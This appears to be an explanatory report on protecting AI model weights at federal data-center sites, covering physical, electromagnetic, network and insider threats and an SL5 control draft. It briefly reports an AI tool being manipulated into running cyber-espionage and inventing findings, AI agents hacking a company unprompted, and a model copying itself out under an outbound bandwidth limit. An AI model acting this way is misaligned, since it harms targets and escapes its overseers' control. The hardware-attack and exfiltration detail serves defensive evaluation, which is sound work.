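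Two of the earlier reports the inspector general listed concern ordinary visitors and workers, so they are also useful for judging a data center. In 2005, after a tip about a leased facility at the Y-12 complex, inspectors found that 16 foreign construction workers with false documents had entered the complex several times. In 2008 they confirmed that an employee of the neighboring laboratory had brought a laptop into a restricted area against the rules, and someone could have planted a device just as easily. Staff took six days to report the laptop, and as many as 37 others might have come in improperly.

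The case is limited evidence because it is 14 years old and the activists wanted publicity. There is also no sign that they tried to get inside the uranium building, so the intrusion did not test its walls. Still, a leased data center will almost certainly have weaker protection than Y-12 had. The list of broken cameras, the false alarm rate and the results of unannounced drills are more useful for judging a data center's security than the height of its fence.

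### Signals that leak through walls

Computers emit radio waves and cause small changes in the current they draw, and a sensitive receiver nearby can sometimes recover data from these signals. Governments call the study of these leaks, and the protection against them, TEMPEST. The leaks carry little data compared with a network cable, so an attacker would more plausibly go after an encryption key or a password than terabytes of weights. A key can be enough to obtain the weights if the attacker already has an encrypted copy of them.

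Thiergart and colleagues want the building to block these signals. Their draft calls for radio shielding around every area with access to protected models, separately conditioned power so that nobody can read activity from the power line, and no wireless devices inside. The racks that process the weights need their own shielded enclosures. The draft also requires soundproofing against eavesdroppers and bans windows except where safety codes mandate them. Cables that carry the enclave's traffic out of the hardened area must run in protected conduits with alarms.

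Nearly all of this is construction work, and the draft calls for designing it in from the start as far as practicable. The land helps by adding distance, because signals weaken as they spread and a large fenced site keeps eavesdroppers further away. That advantage disappears if a public road runs past the building, as one does through the parcel beside the Oak Ridge laboratory. A classified enclave normally meets rules like these already, but on a leased parcel the question of shielding should be raised before construction begins.

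### Why a person beside the server still matters

Some AI companies hope to rely less on physical security. Confidential computing is a set of processor features that keep data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. It could let a company run its model in a data center that it does not own or fully trust. The protected part of the processor is called a trusted execution environment. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that it separates the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it. The processor can also sign an attestation, a statement that it is running the approved code in protected mode. A careful customer checks the attestation before sending anything valuable, including weights.

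In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on this technology. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Type of memory | Protection it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Intel's and AMD's |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel's |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5, the newer type | Intel's and AMD's latest, and through them Nvidia's |

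Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier estimates put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts and argue that a hobbyist could do the same. That puts it within the budget of even RAND's weakest category of attacker, an amateur with up to $1,000. For most people, the main obstacle is getting physical access to the server.

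These attacks require opening the machine and working on its motherboard, and the TEE.fail team also changed the operating system of the computers it attacked. A technician could do this during a maintenance slot, but a burglar could hardly do it in three minutes. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, names data center maintenance staff as one possible route and says the attack leaves no trace.

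The attacks exploit the same weakness. Current server processors encrypt the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text every time, so an observer can learn from the repetition. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on ways to limit the damage, calls this a root cause and concludes that fixing it requires changes to the processor's hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix current chips with an update.

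Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no fix because its protection does not cover physical attacks. Both positions are consistent with what the companies had published before. But many customers bought the technology so that they would not have to trust the building's operator, who has physical access. Chuang and colleagues call this a gap between the threat the chips were designed for and the way people use them.

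For model weights, the forged attestation is probably the worst part of the attack. The TEE.fail researchers extracted the key that Intel's system uses to certify a machine. They could use it to run AI work on unprotected graphics processors and still pass Nvidia's check, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* also describes. A company that released its weights to any machine with a valid attestation could send them to an attacker.

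Chuang and colleagues report that some services have responded to the disclosure by checking that a processor is in a known secure data center before trusting it. *TEE Anchor* states that tightly guarded data centers resist such attacks better. A guarded site therefore gives the weights protection that the processor's own features currently cannot.

A government fence around the campus does little to stop people who are allowed through it. If a developer builds on leased land and rents space to an AI company, the developer's technicians go through the gate every morning, and they are the people confidential computing was supposed to guard against. The server room needs its own controls, such as a record of every time somebody opens a server case. The SL5 draft requires two authorized people in the room at all times. Somebody could also tamper with the hardware before delivery, and the guards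 would let it in.

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues want future AI chips to resist physical tampering on their own, and they advise pressing chipmakers early. Today's chips do not fully meet the draft's requirements, partly because Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the protections of the ordinary processor beside them.

### What only a government can add

A company can install fences and shielded rooms and hire armed guards anywhere, but it cannot put a site under federal trespass law, give its guards federal powers of arrest or control the airspace overhead.

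Trespass on private land is normally a matter for state law, and the penalties are often small. Federal law makes it a crime to enter military bases for a prohibited purpose, and the Atomic Energy Act lets DOE make unauthorized entry to its property a federal offense. The threat of prosecution did not keep out the three Y-12 activists, who faced federal charges of property destruction, property depredation and trespassing, according to Oak Ridge Today (2012). It should work better on a burglar who wants to avoid prison, but hardly at all on a foreign intelligence officer who plans to leave the country or never enter it.

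Armed officers probably matter more. DOE can authorize guards at its sites to carry firearms and make arrests, and at Y-12 special agents from the inspector general's office took the activists into custody. Private guards can also carry guns, subject to state law, but usually have little more power to arrest than any other citizen. A private guard who arrives in five minutes leaves an intruder less time than a federal guard who arrives in fifteen, but the federal force can bring more people and heavier equipment if the first guards are losing.

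Airspace is the clearest difference between government and private sites. The Federal Aviation Administration can restrict drone flights over military bases and sensitive energy sites, and Congress has let the defense and energy departments disable threatening drones at some of their facilities. A private owner generally may not jam a drone or shoot it down. A flight restriction won't stop a drone by itself, but it lets guards treat any unexpected drone as suspicious.

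| Kind of site | Federal trespass law | Armed officers | Airspace limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leased federal parcel | Only if the agency keeps the land under its own entry rules; state law otherwise | The company's guards and local police, unless the lease or a service agreement adds the agency's force | Only if a restriction for the neighboring site also covers the parcel |
| Controlled laboratory area | Normally yes | Normally yes, though a research laboratory may have a much smaller force than a weapons plant | Varies by site |
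| Classified enclave | Depends on the land around it | Has a required alarm response, but the responders may be private if the enclave is in a contractor's office | Depends on the land around it |

The enclave's entries may be surprising, but the government approves such rooms inside ordinary office buildings. Whether an enclave benefits from federal law, officers and airspace limits depends on the surrounding site. An enclave inside Y-12 would have all three, while one in a contractor's headquarters might have none.

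A tenant on a leased parcel has to negotiate for these benefits. The most useful clause would name the force that responds to alarms, set a maximum response time and require regular drills. It should also specify what the force protects first in an emergency, because a force that guards nuclear material will presumably protect that material before a tenant's servers.

### Sabotage

RAND's security levels concern theft, so a site could score well on them and still be easy to destroy. Thiergart and colleagues, however, include sabotage among the threats to SL5 systems, and they choose building rules based on whether the owner wants protection against it.

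On March 1, 2026, during the Iran war, drones directly hit two Amazon cloud data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed this in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). According to AP, the strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused further damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

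In September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

No fence or guard force would have stopped those drones, and air defense is the one protection here that depends on a government. Kentucky is much farther from any hostile launch site than Bahrain, so the more immediate risk for an American campus is a small drone launched from a car or an attack on the substation outside the gate. A military base may have better defenses against both, but it is also a more obvious target in a war, and a data center there would share that risk.

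The usual way to protect against losing a building is to keep a second copy of the data somewhere else. That would have been sensible and harmless for most of Amazon's customers, but a second copy of a model's weights gives attackers another place to steal them from.

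## Test the network connections

Fences and guards don't stop an attacker who comes in over the network. Remote intrusion, the route with the most entries on RAND's list, has worked against several DOE sites that most people would call secure.

### Intrusions at guarded sites

In April 2011, about 530 employees of the Oak Ridge laboratory received an email that seemed to come from its human resources department. Fifty-seven of them clicked the link, Softpedia reported, and the page behind it used an unpatched flaw in Internet Explorer to infect at least two computers. The malware waited a week before sending data to an outside server, according to eWeek. Administrators noticed at once and cleaned the machines, but found more infected ones and cut the whole laboratory off from the internet on April 15. It was still offline ten days later, though a spokeswoman told Route Fifty (2011) that work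 inside had continued normally.

The laboratory's deputy director said the thieves got only a "few megabytes". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Oak Ridge National Laboratory* puts the loss at about one gigabyte and lists China as the suspected sponsor. Either amount is tiny compared with a terabyte of weights, but the malware had barely started when the administrators caught it. The attackers appear to have targeted business systems, and eWeek reported that the supercomputers and other sensitive networks stayed secure.

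Warning staff about phishing emails, which trick people into opening something harmful, probably helps less than one would hope. CIO Insight's *Phishing Attack Hits National Labs* describes a wave of about 1,100 phishing attempts at the laboratory in 2007. In 2011, about one in nine recipients still clicked.

In November 2023, hackers stole Idaho National Laboratory staff records from Oracle HCM, a federally approved vendor system outside the lab, according to the lab's *November 2023 data breach update* (2023). The theft affected 45,047 employees, former employees, spouses and dependents, according to The Record's *More than 45,000 affected by cyberattack on Idaho nuclear research lab*. It did not affect the lab's own network. Hacktivists then leaked the records online, where anyone looking for an employee to bribe or trick could read them.

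The 2025 case came closer to the weapons program. Attackers found a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, before Microsoft did. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reported that Microsoft had identified three Chinese groups using SharePoint flaws as early as July 7, and that the hack affected hundreds of organizations, including DOE's nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) reported breaches in other parts of DOE as well. A DOE spokesman told ProPublica that the department was "minimally impacted" and knew of no sensitive or classified information the attackers had obtained.

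Attackers also used SharePoint flaws to enter the NNSA's Kansas City plant, which makes roughly 80% of the non-nuclear parts in US nuclear weapons. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*, quoting the trade publication CSO Online, dates the intrusion to August and names Chinese state hackers and Russian criminals as possible culprits. ExecutiveBiz dates it to July 18, the day before Microsoft issued its fixes, which would mean the plant could not have patched the software in time. DOE said the breach affected "a very small number of systems", which it later restored, and the attackers reportedly reached only IT systems, according to Eberly's *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility*.

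DOE credited its wide use of Microsoft's cloud for the limited damage, Israel National News reported, citing Bloomberg. Quartz explained that the flaw affected only organizations that ran SharePoint on their own servers. So the vulnerable software at the NNSA was on the agency's own machines, while Idaho lost data that a vendor held for it elsewhere. These cases suggest that a server's location is a poor guide to who can log in to it.

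No public account of these breaches describes an intruder on a classified network. Effective isolation may explain this, but a government would also be slow to disclose a breach of one. In 2008, malware from an infected flash drive at a US base in the Middle East spread through the military's classified and unclassified systems, and the Pentagon took two years to disclose it.

### What 2026 adds

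Reports from this year show a similar pattern, although officials have published few details:

- Hackers breached the Homeland Security Information Network, which agencies and outside partners use to share sensitive but unclassified information, according to DiMolfetta's *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say* (2026).
- The Justice Department disrupted a long-running Chinese-backed campaign against at least seven federal agencies or institutions, according to Scripps News' *DOJ shuts down China-sponsored hacking tools that targeted federal agencies* (2026). Court records list DOE and power companies among the targets, and the hackers worked through compromised internet-connected devices, as Jones (2026) reported in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*.
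- In November, hackers got into an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A source in DiMolfetta's *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (2026) said that the incident did not affect classified systems. Attacks also hit the Treasury and the FBI that month, but officials described no wider attack, according to Ancell (2026), in *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach*.

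In August, freezers failed at grocery stores on military bases across the country, and the Pentagon is investigating a suspected cyberattack (DiMolfetta, *Pentagon investigates suspected cyberattack behind military freezer failures*, 2026). Officials suspect Iran but have not fully confirmed its involvement (DiMolfetta, *Officials suspect Iran in series of cyberattacks on military base freezers*, 2026).

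Networked controllers also run the cooling in a data center. An attacker who reaches them could stop the servers, and might also get into the servers if the cooling system shares their network. It would help to know whether the building's controls have their own network and which contractors can log in from outside.

### Closing the route in layers

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has the most detailed public plan for keeping remote attackers away from weights.

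The outermost layer is the air gap around the whole network where a company develops, trains and uses its protected models. Oak Ridge's phishing email could not have reached such a network, and the malware would have had no outside server to contact.

The network can still span several buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues give the example of an office in San Francisco. Each building has to meet the same physical security rules, because an intruder in the office is already on the protected side of the gap. The most vulnerable point of a data center on a guarded base could therefore be a rented office 2,000 miles away.

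Some things, including training data and new code, have to cross the gap. The draft requires a physically separate staging area for outside data, where automated tools scan for hidden attacks and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available tools are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

Staff also have to keep sensitive work on the isolated side. In September 2025, DOE notified a contractor that it would investigate the processing of classified information on unapproved computers at a Nevada National Security Sites laboratory in Santa Barbara, California (U.S. Department of Energy, *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC*, 2025).

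The air-gapped network contains the weight enclave, which holds only the systems that need direct access to the weights for training, running, fine-tuning or studying the model's internal workings. Most other work happens outside the enclave. For example, if a model designs an experiment and writes the code for it, that code runs on confined machines in the wider network. A company can have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly.

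The next layer restricts machines in the enclave to running software on an approved list. Code must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it enters, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside. This will annoy researchers, who are used to typing a command and seeing the result.

It is not completely secure either. Thiergart and colleagues warn about composition attacks, which combine several individually approved operations to extract data that none of them would release alone. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. One suggestion is to allow only a fixed set of operations that have been checked together, but this would make the software harder to build.

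### How fast the weights can leave

The outbound limit is a hardware cap on how much data can leave the enclave per second, meant to protect the weights if the other layers fail. An intruder who controls every program inside the enclave still cannot raise it. The cap works because weights are much larger than a model's answers. Thiergart and colleagues state this size difference as an assumption and write that a company needs other controls if it does not hold.

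The time to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. To compare connection speeds with the tokens a model handles in normal use, suppose each token takes 16 bits, enough to distinguish 65,536 tokens. Some models have larger vocabularies and need about 18 bits, while compression can reduce the figure.

| Outbound limit | Time for one terabyte to leave | Tokens per second the limit allows |
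|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 625 million |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 62.5 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 6.25 million |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 625,000 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 62,500 |

At 1 megabit per second, an enclave could still support 1,250 AI agents that each write 50 tokens a second continuously. That could be enough for a lot of in-house research. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest ways to fit more work within the limit, such as deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or summarizing results inside it.

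A thief can also shorten the transfer without exceeding the limit. Rounding each weight to half a byte would shrink a model with a trillion weights to half a terabyte, usually with a modest loss of quality, and cut the transfer from 93 days to 46. If several enclaves hold the same model, a thief inside all of them could take a different slice from each. With ten enclaves at 1 megabit per second each, the full terabyte would leave in about nine days.

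However, a thief who uses the entire limit leaves no room for legitimate traffic, which somebody should notice. A thief who hid in a tenth of the traffic would need about two and a half years to steal each terabyte, and the model would probably be out of date by then.

The limit only slows theft, so the owner must use the extra time to find the intruder. At 1 megabit per second, an intruder who goes unnoticed for a year could take nearly four terabytes. Thiergart and colleagues therefore also want companies to track all outgoing data and look for information hidden in ordinary-looking output.

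### Why a public service cannot do the same

A service that answers millions of people cannot be air-gapped, and it needs far more than 1 megabit per second of bandwidth. RAND noted that customers expect commercial models to be available online at all times, which limits how far the models can be isolated.

In October 2025, OpenAI said that the programming interface through which other companies use its models was handling 6 billion tokens a minute, or 100 million a second. At 16 bits per token, that is 1.6 gigabits per second, which is 1,600 times a limit of 1 megabit per second and fast enough to send out a terabyte in 83 minutes. The token count is more than a year old, leaves out the ChatGPT app and has very likely grown.

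This overstates the problem, because the figure probably includes the text that customers send in, which an outbound limit doesn't affect. If a tenth of the tokens are answers, the limit could be 160 megabits per second, and a terabyte would take about 14 hours to send out. If the traffic were spread evenly over 100 enclaves, each would need 1.6 megabits per second, and a thief in one enclave would need 58 days. But the company would then have 100 copies of the weights to guard, and a thief who got into all of the enclaves would again need only 14 hours.

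A service open to the public can still keep its weights in an enclave, run only approved software there and limit traffic to just above its normal level. These measures would make remote theft slower and easier to notice, but they are much weaker than an air gap. The risk of remote theft therefore depends more on how a campus is used than on who owns the land. A company can isolate the network at a site used for training or in-house research, but not at one that serves customers, even if it is on an air base.

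### Links between sites

Large companies rarely work from one building, so their data travels between sites on cables that other people can reach. An encryptor at each end scrambles the traffic. The SL5 draft requires at least two in a row on every such link, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw or hidden back door in one maker's product does not expose the data. This requirement follows the "Rule of Two" of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's secret communications. Each encryptor must also meet the third of four levels in the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment.

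The NSA certifies "Type 1" encryptors to a higher standard, but only the government and its contractors have access to them. A relationship with the government could therefore improve a network directly. A lease alone doesn't create that relationship, but a tenant could ask for Type 1 access while negotiating the lease. The NSA would presumably have a say in whether to grant it.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by a leading state, even with several encryptors in series. For transfers that exceed the outbound limit, their draft requires a courier to carry encrypted drives. That would make it very hard to train one model across several campuses, because the sites normally exchange huge amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could synchronize once a day by carrying drives between them.

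### The model at Los Alamos

OpenAI has already made a similar delivery to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which runs the company's o3 model on a supercomputer called Venado. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI representatives and armed guards brought the weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases in May 2025.

The two sides had announced the agreement that January. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), Venado would serve researchers from Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. For the work on nuclear security, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances.

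Venado first did a wide range of ordinary science. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), published that May, says the plan was always to move it to the secure network. Vox dates the move to August. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 and had moved to a classified network earlier in the year.

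The laboratory's supercomputers have no connection to the wider internet, according to Vox. Staff type questions to the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Because three laboratories in two states share the machine, its classified network presumably uses government-grade encryptors to protect data sent over long distances.

The guards and fences at Los Alamos would hinder someone trying to steal the drives, but they don't stop phishing. They were already there in 2007, when news reports listed the laboratory among the targets of the phishing wave that hit Oak Ridge. The obstacle for a remote attacker is the isolated network. If the laboratory had put Venado on its ordinary office network, an employee who clicked on the wrong link could have given that attacker a foothold.

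Vox reports that the isolation cut off several research projects, and that this was a big reason for planning two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less secret science. The arrangement also works better for a few thousand cleared users than for a business. It protects only that one copy of o3, and OpenAI was serving the same model to the public from ordinary data centers at the time.

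### When AI does the hacking

Remote intrusion used to take skilled people months, but Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how AI has started to change that. A group that Anthropic identified with high confidence as Chinese state-sponsored manipulated the company's Claude Code tool into attacking about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, from scouting targets to collecting stolen data, while people made a few important decisions.

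If human labor limits a hacking group, automating 80% to 90% of it lets the same people run five to ten times as many operations. But Anthropic reported that only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its work. Models have improved a great deal in the year since. *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach* (Yildirim, 2026) discusses this summer's breach, in which OpenAI's agents did the hacking without being asked.

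The US government has treated these abilities as a security matter. According to Fortune (2026), in June 2026 it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model and imposed export controls that made Anthropic cut off foreign access to two of its best models. A thief who stole the weights of such a model could use the model to hack other targets.

The invented prices from the first section show how this affects a site. In the most favorable example, a thief could break in for $3 million without the federal perimeter. With it, the cheapest route was remote intrusion at $8 million, so the perimeter added $5 million to the attacker's cost. Suppose that $6 million of the $8 million is labor and that AI does 80% of it without adding much cost. Remote intrusion then costs about $3.2 million, and the perimeter adds only about $200,000.

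AI helps burglars less than it helps remote attackers. It can help plan a break-in, but someone still has to cross the fence, and one burglar cannot visit 30 data centers at once. Remote intrusion will probably keep getting easier relative to burglary, so a perimeter will add less and less to the difficulty of stealing the weights unless the company also improves its network.

Defenders have the same tools. In August, CyberScoop reported that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had called for a surge in AI-powered defense while a narrow "defenders' window" remained open. But the research unit of the security firm Palo Alto Networks warned that AI had already shifted the balance of power toward attackers.

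Approved software is probably the layer of the SL5 draft most exposed to this change, since an AI can search for an overlooked flaw day and night. The outbound limit is the least affected, because sending a terabyte over a 1 megabit per second connection takes 93 days however clever the attacker is. The limit would also slow a model that tried to copy itself out, a risk that Thiergart and colleagues treat as a form of insider threat.

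## Test the protection against insiders

An employee who works with a model already has a badge and a password, so fences and firewalls do little to stop that person from stealing the weights. An evaluator can start to judge this risk by listing everyone who can access the weights, where each of them works, and who checked their background.

### Who can reach the weights

At a commercial data center, the list might look like this:

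| People with possible access | Where they usually work | Do they pass the site's gate? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who train and test the model | An office in another city, or at home | No |
| Engineers who run the servers remotely | An office in another city, or at home | No |
| Technicians who replace broken parts | The server rooms | Yes |
| Guards, cleaners and electricians | Around the site | Yes |
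| Suppliers' support staff | Elsewhere, sometimes abroad | Only when they visit |

The first two groups probably have the widest access. A researcher in San Francisco who is allowed to load the weights could copy them without passing the guards in Kentucky.

The length of the list matters too. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning thief in a given year. If people decide independently, the chance that at least one of n people does so is:

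1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

With 500 people on the list, that is about 39% a year, and with 20 people it is about 2%. To get the same reduction from better vetting alone, the company would have to make each of the 500 people 25 times less likely to steal. Cutting the list is usually easier, and a company can do it on any land.

### What a clearance involves

A US security clearance is the government's decision that a person may see classified information. A government agency or a company with classified work has to sponsor the applicant. The applicant fills in a long form, the SF-86, which asks about homes, jobs, relatives, debts, drug use, arrests and foreign contacts. Investigators check records and, for the higher levels, interview the applicant and people who know them. Officials then weigh the results against 13 guidelines, which include foreign influence and money problems.

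The checks continue after approval. Automated systems search criminal and financial records for new problems, and clearance holders must report things such as foreign travel, close foreign contacts and arrests. Lying on the clearance form is a crime.

The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022), the order that governs DOE clearances, ties them to classified information and special nuclear material, which is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The weights of a commercial model are neither, so a tenant's staff on a leased federal parcel would normally hold no clearance. People who work for long periods inside a controlled laboratory area usually need a federal badge, but the background check for a badge is much less thorough.

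A company gets into the clearance system through classified work. FISWG's *Standard Practice Procedures*, a sample rulebook for contractors, starts from a security agreement with the Department of Defense. A tenant might have some cleared employees because of other contracts, as OpenAI does. The government's continuing checks would cover those employees but not the tenant's other staff.

### Cleared people at guarded sites

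Clearances and guards have failed together several times, including at the places where DOE now offers land or runs AI models.

According to the History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2020), Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled to Britain, had clearance for the British atomic project from 1941. In 1943 he joined the Manhattan Project, the US program to build the first atomic bombs. Los Alamos, where he worked on the bomb's design, had fences, guards and censors who read the mail. The Americans accepted him because Britain assured them it had cleared everyone it sent. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, knew of reports that he was a communist. One of its officers thought he would be safer in America because he would find it hard to meet communists there. Fuchs met a Soviet courier in New York and later in Santa Fe, outside the laboratory's gate, and handed over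 notes.

The failure at the start of this case could easily happen at a shared data center. The developer and the AI company may each accept the other's assurances about its staff, the company's engineers and the developer's technicians, without checking them.

George Koval, a Soviet military intelligence agent, had access to more of his site than most scientists did. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932 and trained there as an agent. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* describes how he returned to the United States in 1940 by walking through the San Francisco control point with a ship's captain. The US Army drafted him under his real name, tested him, sent him to college and, in 1944, assigned him to Oak Ridge.

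The Army made him a health physics officer, so he measured radiation throughout the site. The job came with top-secret clearance and let him go almost anywhere. He reported on the production of polonium, which the bomb needed to start its chain reaction. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he had the same freedom at a secret laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, where he learned how the polonium part worked. Modern data centers also have people whose jobs take them everywhere, such as fire inspectors and cooling engineers, and they may get less attention than the researchers.

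Smithsonian Magazine lists several possible reasons why nobody caught Koval. Investigators were looking for German agents, the project's military head distrusted the FBI and used Army investigators instead, and wartime officials valued talent over clean records. Los Alamos National Laboratory has described another Soviet spy from the Army's technical unit, Oscar Seborer, who served at Oak Ridge before moving to Los Alamos in 1944. Historians confirmed his spying only in 2019.

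Roy Oakley worked for a contractor that was dismantling the old K-25 uranium plant, in the industrial park that contains Site Area B, the second parcel DOE offered at Oak Ridge in 2025. CBS News' *FBI Sting Nabs Janitor Selling Nuke Parts* describes him as a laborer with a moderate clearance who also escorted other workers. In 2006 he was supposed to break up some enrichment equipment, but he smuggled out six pieces, including three tubes about four inches long. The technology was old but still secret.

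Oakley then phoned French diplomats in three cities and offered to sell the parts. The French turned him down and told the FBI. In January 2007 he sold the parts for $200,000 in cash to an undercover agent who he thought represented a foreign government. He had been told that the material was secret, according to Space Daily's *Former Employee Pleads Guilty To Leaking Nuclear Secrets* (2009), so better training probably would not have stopped him. His plea deal carried a six-year sentence.

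Jack Teixeira's case shows how a similar failure can happen in a modern classified enclave. Teixeira, an Air National Guard member, maintained computer systems at a base in Massachusetts. He held a top-secret clearance and worked in a guarded room with an isolated network. From 2022 he posted secret intelligence to a group on Discord, an online chat service, first by typing it out and later by photographing printed documents. His supervisors caught him taking notes on classified material and told him to stop looking at subjects unrelated to his job, but they let him keep his access. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

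People around Teixeira had seen warning signs, so the clearance process had a second chance to stop him. Whether a company would do better depends on whether its supervisors must report such signs to someone who can suspend access.

### The engineer at Google

The best-documented theft at an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019 to work on its AI data centers. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a federal jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing more than 2,000 pages of confidential material. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The department does not list model weights among the material he took.

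According to the indictment, as summarized in the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google's leak-detection software missed this. At about 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of plain text come to roughly 6 megabytes, or about one part in 170,000 of a terabyte. A terabyte of weights is too large to copy this way, so Ding's method is a stronger warning about design secrets than about weights.

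The case also showed that entry logs can't confirm who used a badge. Another Google employee scanned Ding's badge at a US office while Ding was in China. Google found this on surveillance footage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). Thiergart and colleagues therefore want mantraps at the entrances to secure areas. These are small spaces between two locked doors that require more than one form of identification and have sensors to detect a second person.

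The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August 2026 the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the state, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reported. Ding apparently had ordinary business ambitions and took the trade secrets without help from a spy agency.

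Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day in prison for the remaining counts (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

These cases also give a rough idea of what it costs to recruit an insider. Oakley accepted $200,000. A Chinese startup offered Ding about $14,800 a month, or $178,000 a year, plus a bonus and stock. Both sums are well below the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for a crime syndicate. Leading AI engineers now earn far more, so bribing one would probably cost much more, but data center technicians and guards don't earn such salaries.

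### How the thefts came to light

| Person | Time from theft to exposure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | About 5 years | Intercepted Soviet messages, then interviews with MI5 |
| Koval | About 10 years to an FBI investigation; about 63 years to public confirmation | Unclear for the FBI; Russia honored him publicly in 2007 |
| Oakley | About 3 months | The buyers he approached told the FBI |
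| Teixeira | More than a year | Group members spread the documents, and reporters noticed |
| Ding | 19 months | A tip about his startup's presentation in Beijing |

Ding's theft came to light three days after he resigned. The Wire China reported that a tip reached Google's security officials on December 29, 2023, and that investigators then found the uploads in his laptop's activity logs. The evidence had been in the logs since May 2022, but apparently nobody had looked for it.

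No guard found the stolen material at a gate in any of these accounts. Searches may still be useful, because successful searches and thieves who give up rarely make the news. Several million Americans hold clearances, and very few of them leak anything. These cases are better evidence about the rare failures, which can stay hidden for months or years.

Such delays are especially damaging for model weights because the owner can't recall a stolen copy when the tip arrives. The best protection against insiders is therefore to make sure that no one person can take the weights alone.

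### Two people and two approvals

Thiergart and colleagues sort all jobs at a company into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by how close they are to the weights and critical systems. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, and the rules get stricter at each level.

| Level | Main checks and duties |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Periodic criminal record checks, account audits, a confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
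| SenL-3 | Adds reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and their references, and notice of travel |
| SenL-5, the people in charge of weights | Adds intensive monitoring, special handling rules and restrictions after leaving the company |

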